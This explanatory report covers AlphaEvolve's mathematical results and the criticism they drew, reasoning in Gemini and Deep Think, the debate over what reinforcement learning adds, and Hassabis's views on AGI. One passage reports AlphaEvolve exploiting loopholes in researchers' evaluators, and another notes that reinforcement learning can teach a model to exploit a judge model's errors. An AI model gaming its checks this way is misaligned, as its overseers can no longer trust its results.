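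In theory, much lower exponents were already available when AlphaEvolve came out. The best known was about 2.37, although the algorithms that achieve it are impractical. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, and Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) gave an explicit algorithm for it. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so no method can have a lower one. Many researchers had expected matrix multiplication to be almost as fast as writing down the entries, as Maier notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof and confirmed it with two separate checking programs (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

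AlphaEvolve's result is therefore a record for one small size, with little effect on the theory of large matrices. AlphaEvolve also isn't designed to find lower bounds. As Georgiev and colleagues explain, it looks for good examples and doesn't prove limits that apply to every possible example.

### Davis's objections

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), the computer scientist Ernest Davis was impressed by the range of problems, the engineering results and the reduction in samples from millions to thousands, but sceptical about how much the mathematical results mattered.

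Davis objected that the 48-multiplication method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones. One complex multiplication takes three real multiplications, so the method could need anywhere from 50 to 144 real multiplications for real matrices. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas and Pernet, 2025) removed this problem by transforming AlphaEvolve's method into one that has only rational coefficients and still uses 48 multiplications. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) later improved its accuracy. Davis's doubts about practical value remain reasonable, since extra additions can easily cancel out the saving of one multiplication in 49.

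He also compared the new kissing arrangement with the previous record of 592, which came from a general study of geometric symmetry that also produced records in other dimensions. He thought the earlier study was more interesting and more likely to lead to further results.

Google DeepMind had published only the problems on which AlphaEvolve set records, leaving out more than 37 others. Davis asked for the full list, and for the human time, computing and number of attempts behind each result. In November 2025 Georgiev, Terence Tao and colleagues answered much of this with a study of 67 problems that reports both failures and successes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the problems, improved on several and fell short on some.

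The study reports that setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. On one simple problem, many runs with the cheapest model beat the published record at a cost of a few dollars. Experts in the relevant field always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did, and a useful hint in the prompt almost always helped.

One such hint concerned Nikodym sets in a finite plane with q² points. Every point of the plane must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about q log q points. When the team told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, a figure known from the literature, it immediately began to find much smaller sets. It eventually reached that figure, though it had to find the construction itself.

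*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, suggests that the human contribution is even larger. The experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. This is consistent with a setup time of a few hours, because the first version of a problem may need many revisions before the score rewards the right thing. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in their evaluators. For example, an evaluator that checks whether a function is positive at a limited number of points will accept one that is negative between them.

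Davis's criticism of AlphaEvolve's scope has held up best. He called its range "remarkably narrow" and saw no evidence that it would be useful in science outside mathematics. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments. Georgiev and colleagues say AlphaEvolve is best at results already within reach of current mathematics and is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight.

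People outside Google have also used the method successfully on some problems. Bhan and colleagues, at MIT and ETH Zürich, used OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve, to fill a grid with as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine of their intersections. They established the exact maximum for three grid sizes, for less than $30 each, by finding grids that reached the known upper limit. On seven sizes where the maximum was already known, the method reached it for four, so it can miss solutions that exist. Another open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

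### How much the evolution adds

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve's components by removing them one at a time, using matrix multiplication and kissing numbers as test problems. Without evolution, Gemini was always given the original program rather than successful programs from earlier rounds. Another version removed the background material from the prompt. On the matrix problem, the team also tried using only a small LLM, letting AlphaEvolve change just one function, and preventing Gemini from improving its own instructions. Every change made the results clearly worse for the same computing budget.

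The comparison shows that Gemini does better when it can build on earlier programs. Because the alternative had no access to earlier programs, the comparison doesn't show whether AlphaEvolve needs its elaborate way of choosing them.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. One samples many independent programs from Gemini and keeps the best. The other works in rounds, showing Gemini a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. The paper compared both with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, giving each method a budget of $20 per problem and the same family of Gemini models. The table shows five of the problems.

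| Problem | Better result | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Programs in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
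| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |

Generating programs independently matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and generating them in rounds did so on six. The method with rounds also matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four, though its newer Gemini models may have helped. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so the comparison doesn't show that its database is useless. AlphaEvolve has a very large lead on the kissing number problem, but evolutionary search alone can't explain it, because ShinkaEvolve also uses evolutionary search and did worst on that problem.

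Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, analyzed 121 runs of four such systems, not including AlphaEvolve. About 30% of the lines of code that the LLMs added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings. Structural changes were rarer but more likely to raise a program's score.

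The team then took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their numerical settings with a conventional optimiser, allowing it only 24 evaluations. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. The LLM had provided the structure of these programs, so the results support using an LLM to find new kinds of program more than running a long evolutionary search afterwards. However, runs in this study lasted only 100 rounds, while AlphaEvolve's can last for thousands.

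The largest gain in the tests by Gideoni and colleagues came when the researchers themselves changed the problem. On an inequality from Fourier analysis, where a lower number is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three of their methods matched that. When the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all three reached 0.3482. Hassabis had said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that choosing the right question is the hardest part of science, and that "naive search on top of a model won't be enough" for it.

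## Reinforcement learning and search inside Gemini, and the dispute over what they add

By 2025 Google DeepMind had built into Gemini part of what Hassabis wanted to add to LLMs. Earlier Gemini models began answering immediately. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an experimental model launched in December 2024, reasons at length before answering, and the Gemini 2.5 models do so for every kind of task.

### Thinking before answering

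*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on these models, describes a "thinking" stage that can take tens of thousands of passes through the network before the answer begins. Either the model sets the length of this stage, or the user sets a limit in tokens. Raising the limit makes the model more accurate on tests of mathematics, coding and science.

Google used RL to teach Gemini to use this extra computation well. In such training, a model usually makes many attempts at a task with a checkable answer, such as a calculation with a known result or a program that has to pass tests, and gets a reward for each correct attempt. Gemini 2.5 also learned from rewards given by other models that judge its answers. This partly addresses the problem Dwarkesh Patel raised in 2024, because it extends RL to tasks that no program can check. However, a model that judges answers makes mistakes, and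 RL can teach the model being trained to exploit them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 30.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It is hard to say how much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, because Google had also changed the architecture and the pretraining data.

This kind of thinking is a looser form of search than AlphaGo's. AlphaGo kept an explicit tree of positions and used a value network and a fixed rule to choose which positions to explore next. A thinking model produces one long sequence of text. It can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again, but only if it has learned to. No separate program records the alternatives or sends the model back to a better one.

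Deep Think, a slower mode of Gemini for hard problems, comes closer. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say that Deep Think explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before answering. They don't say how many it explores, how it chooses which to pursue, or how it combines them, so it is unclear whether Deep Think contains anything like a value network.

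For difficult programming problems, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that several Gemini agents each propose a solution, run their code on tests, and revise their work based on all the agents' attempts. This is more like AlphaEvolve's rounds than AlphaGo's tree search, because the agents test whole solutions.

### The 2025 olympiad

In July 2025 an advanced version of Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The year before, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had scored 28 with the help of human translators and days of computation. Deep Think read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. The contest's coordinators graded the proofs, and its president, Gregor Dolinar, said the graders found most of them easy to follow. The coordinators confirmed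 that the answers were correct but did not examine the system that produced them.

An OpenAI model got the same score, with both models solving problems 1 to 5 and failing problem 6 (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI called its model a "general-purpose reasoning LLM" in a post quoted in Neowin's *Google's Gemini matches OpenAI, securing 'gold-medal standard' at Math Olympiad*, and the model had no tools or internet access during the test.

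Luong and Lockhart's team gave Google's model further RL with data on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, a collection of good solutions to other problems, and general hints on olympiad questions. They thank 50 experts for data and evaluations. But Vinay Ramasesh, a researcher on the team, said that Deep Think gets the same score without olympiad problems or contest-specific instructions, according to The Decoder. The standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 31.5%. The gap between the two models therefore probably comes mostly from the additional RL and the longer, parallel thinking, although no published test separates their effects.

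In the contest, Deep Think worked without Lean, which AlphaProof had relied on in both training and search, so it had to notice its own errors. For problems of this difficulty, an LLM with RL and plenty of test-time compute could therefore replace a specialised prover and a formal checker. The general part of Hassabis's proposal, learning from success and spending more computation on hard problems, survived, but explicit AlphaZero-style tree search looks less necessary than it did in 2024.

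Hassabis has described the result inconsistently. In July 2025 he wrote that the model had worked "end-to-end in natural language", according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win*. But in a published conversation, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he said that Deep Think converts a problem into formal language and revises a proof until it is verifiably correct. That description fits AlphaProof much better. Luong and Lockhart, who led the project, say that the approach was based purely on natural language.

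Olympiad success doesn't show how well such a model will do in research, where no official solution exists and errors may be much harder to find. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, found the public version helpful as a research assistant but limited in creativity and sometimes unreliable with citations. In 2026 Google DeepMind built Aletheia, an agent for research mathematics, on top of Deep Think. Aletheia uses an LLM to check and revise proofs as well as to draft them in ordinary language.

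### Does RL teach a model anything new?

Researchers agree that RL makes LLMs answer correctly more often, but disagree about whether it lets them solve problems they couldn't solve before.

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it for one problem, researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

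where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If 2 of 64 attempts are correct, pass@1 is about 3% and pass@8 is about 24%.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts. After RL, it solves the first on 60% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) has risen from 2% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model has a 99% chance of solving each one, while the trained model will almost certainly solve the first and fail the second. RL has made the model more reliable on average but reduced the number of problems it can solve.

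*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) found this pattern in practice. It compared models from several families before and after training with several RL algorithms, on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when k was large. The original models could also already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Training a model on a stronger model's output, by contrast, did add new patterns of reasoning.

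A likely explanation is that RL can reward only what a model already does. AlphaGo Zero's tree search found better moves for its network to imitate, but typical RL for LLMs samples complete answers and has no comparable search to improve on them.

The finding therefore weakens the case for RL more than the case for search. If a model already produces correct answers, but rarely, a system that generates many candidates and has a reliable checker can find them without further training. AlphaEvolve works roughly this way.

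Later work gives Yue and colleagues some support. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites a count on two mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, in which the RL-trained model alone solved only 0–1% of the problems. It also cites experiments in which better sampling, or even training with spurious rewards, reproduced much of the gain from RL. From its own breakdown of the improvement in pass@1, it concludes that RL mostly helps models finish their answers and succeed more consistently, and rarely extends what they can solve. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports interventions on the original version of an RL-trained model as it worked on hard competition problems, and traces the benefit of RL to a few decisions the original would not have made.

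The main evidence on the other side began with ProRL, a 2025 experiment in which Liu and colleagues continued RL for much longer than usual. They reported that prolonged training enlarged the set of problems a model could solve, with the largest gains where the model had started out weak.

*AuXSpec* (2026) gives a clear example from a narrower task, writing specifications of what a program should do. It compares a 27-billion-parameter model before and after RL, with up to 256 attempts at each of about 300 test problems.

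| Result | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Solved within 256 attempts | 85.7% | 96.3% |
| Problems only this version solved | 1 | 33 |

Neither version solved the other 10 hard problems. The trained model solved 88.2% with eight attempts, more than the original did with 256. This is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found, and the difference is too large to be explained by a few lucky attempts. The gap narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 percentage points between 128 and 256 attempts, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve. The original might have solved more with thousands of attempts, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 23% chance of solving it within 256.

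*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL improves simple skills that a model can already practise, and that the model then combines them into longer chains of reasoning that were absent before. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole chain about once in a million attempts. If RL on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will complete the chain about 12% of the time.

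Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, since the original model could have produced the solution in principle. For anyone who can't run a million attempts, or has no checker to pick out the correct one, the ability is new in practice. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the debate, concludes that RL mainly makes a model more selective on tasks it can already do, but may produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of its competence. This would explain much of the conflict between the experiments, and it fits AlphaProof, which learned from easier variants of problems it could not yet solve.

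### What Hassabis thought was still missing

Hassabis continued to describe thinking models in AlphaGo's terms. In a January 2025 interview, *Demis Hassabis on what's next after his Nobel Prize* (Albergotti, 2025), he said that faster chips would allow more "searching over the thinking space". He also wanted systems to plan using a world model, a model of how the physical world behaves, and thought they needed a memory that kept only what was important.

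Late that year, Hannah Fry asked him on Google DeepMind's podcast whether LLMs would have an equivalent of AlphaZero, which had improved on AlphaGo by learning without human games. According to Versolexis's transcript, he said the laboratory was still trying to build something like AlphaGo. LLMs supplied the knowledge, he said, but the search or thinking on top of them was at an early stage. A system that discovered knowledge for itself, as AlphaZero had, could come afterwards. He did not think the limits of human data were holding models back yet. He thought the larger problem was that nobody knew how to use the models as reliably as AlphaGo had used its networks.

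David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and the RL researcher Richard Sutton argued in their 2025 essay on the "era of experience" that what systems learn from their own actions should replace human data as the main source of progress. Hassabis agreed with the goal but saw it as less urgent. He still favored starting from what people have already written, which in 2024 he had called the quickest route.

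Fry also asked why models that win olympiad medals make basic mistakes in school mathematics. Hassabis thought there were several causes. For instance, a model that receives text in chunks may not see each letter, and so miscounts the letters in a word. He also said that models did not consistently use their thinking time to check their work, and estimated progress on this at perhaps 50%. AlphaGo's search routinely tested the network's first choice against alternatives, but a thinking model does this only when its own reasoning leads it to, which doesn't always happen.

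In January 2026 Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs. His candidates were continual learning (learning after a model's release), better memory, more efficient use of long contexts, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He was sure that large foundation models would be a key component of AGI, and questioned only whether they would be the only one.

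This was close to Hassabis's 2024 view that scale was "necessary, but probably insufficient", and he still leaned towards needing more than scale. In 2024 he had concentrated on planning like AlphaZero's as the missing piece. By 2026 he listed planning among several missing pieces and gave continual learning at least as much prominence. AlphaGo offers less guidance on continual learning, because its networks stopped learning before a match. Hassabis pointed instead to AlphaZero, while acknowledging that its methods might not work outside games.

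His estimates of when AGI will arrive have varied. In a January 2025 interview he thought it was probably three to five years away. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a post on a discussion forum, objects that researchers had worked for decades on most of the capabilities he said were missing, so he had little reason to expect all of them so soon. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away, and in June 2026 he said it was "on the cusp", according to *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google's Still Winning AI Talent* (2026). The January 2026 estimate may differ partly because it was for a demanding standard that included the best human science and art as well as physical skills.

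### Solving a conjecture and inventing one

Hassabis's standard for AGI includes asking good questions. A system should be able to invent a conjecture that mathematicians find important, as well as prove one they supply. He suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. He told Kantrowitz that current systems were nowhere near this, however many Erdős problems they solved.

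The distinction shows a limit of his template, which depends on an automatic way to score success. A program can't easily score whether a new question is deep or fruitful, and mathematicians may need years to find out. More search would not help much until someone found a usable way to score such questions.

Solving a conjecture can still be a major discovery, and general models made rapid progress at it. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős had proposed in 1946 that, among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. OpenAI called this a central conjecture in discrete geometry in its announcement, which is listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*.

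The disproof is strong evidence that AI can find important mathematics that is not in human data, which is the central claim Google DeepMind makes for its own systems. It is weaker evidence about which methods make this possible. People who think that scaling general models is enough can cite the disproof and OpenAI's olympiad result. But laboratories now scale RL and thinking time along with model size, so a general model's success does not necessarily show that next-token prediction alone is enough. To measure what RL and thinking time add, researchers would have to test the same base model on the problem with and without each.

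### AI's part in Google DeepMind's own progress

AI research is another test of these methods, because researchers can try many ideas by running experiments. AlphaEvolve had already made Gemini's training slightly faster. If models could propose, test and improve ideas well enough, Google DeepMind should be able to develop the next models faster.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Models were automating parts of the work, but people remained involved. On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis's successor as head of the laboratory, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, as a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) links this to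 the release of four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. AI writes more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, according to The News International, yet about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions. AI could save engineers a great deal of time without speeding up the whole process much if choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results take as long as before. Kavukcuoglu also spoke several weeks later and gave no measurement to compare with the October finding. Frequent releases are weak evidence of faster research, since a company can release models more often without improving them more quickly.
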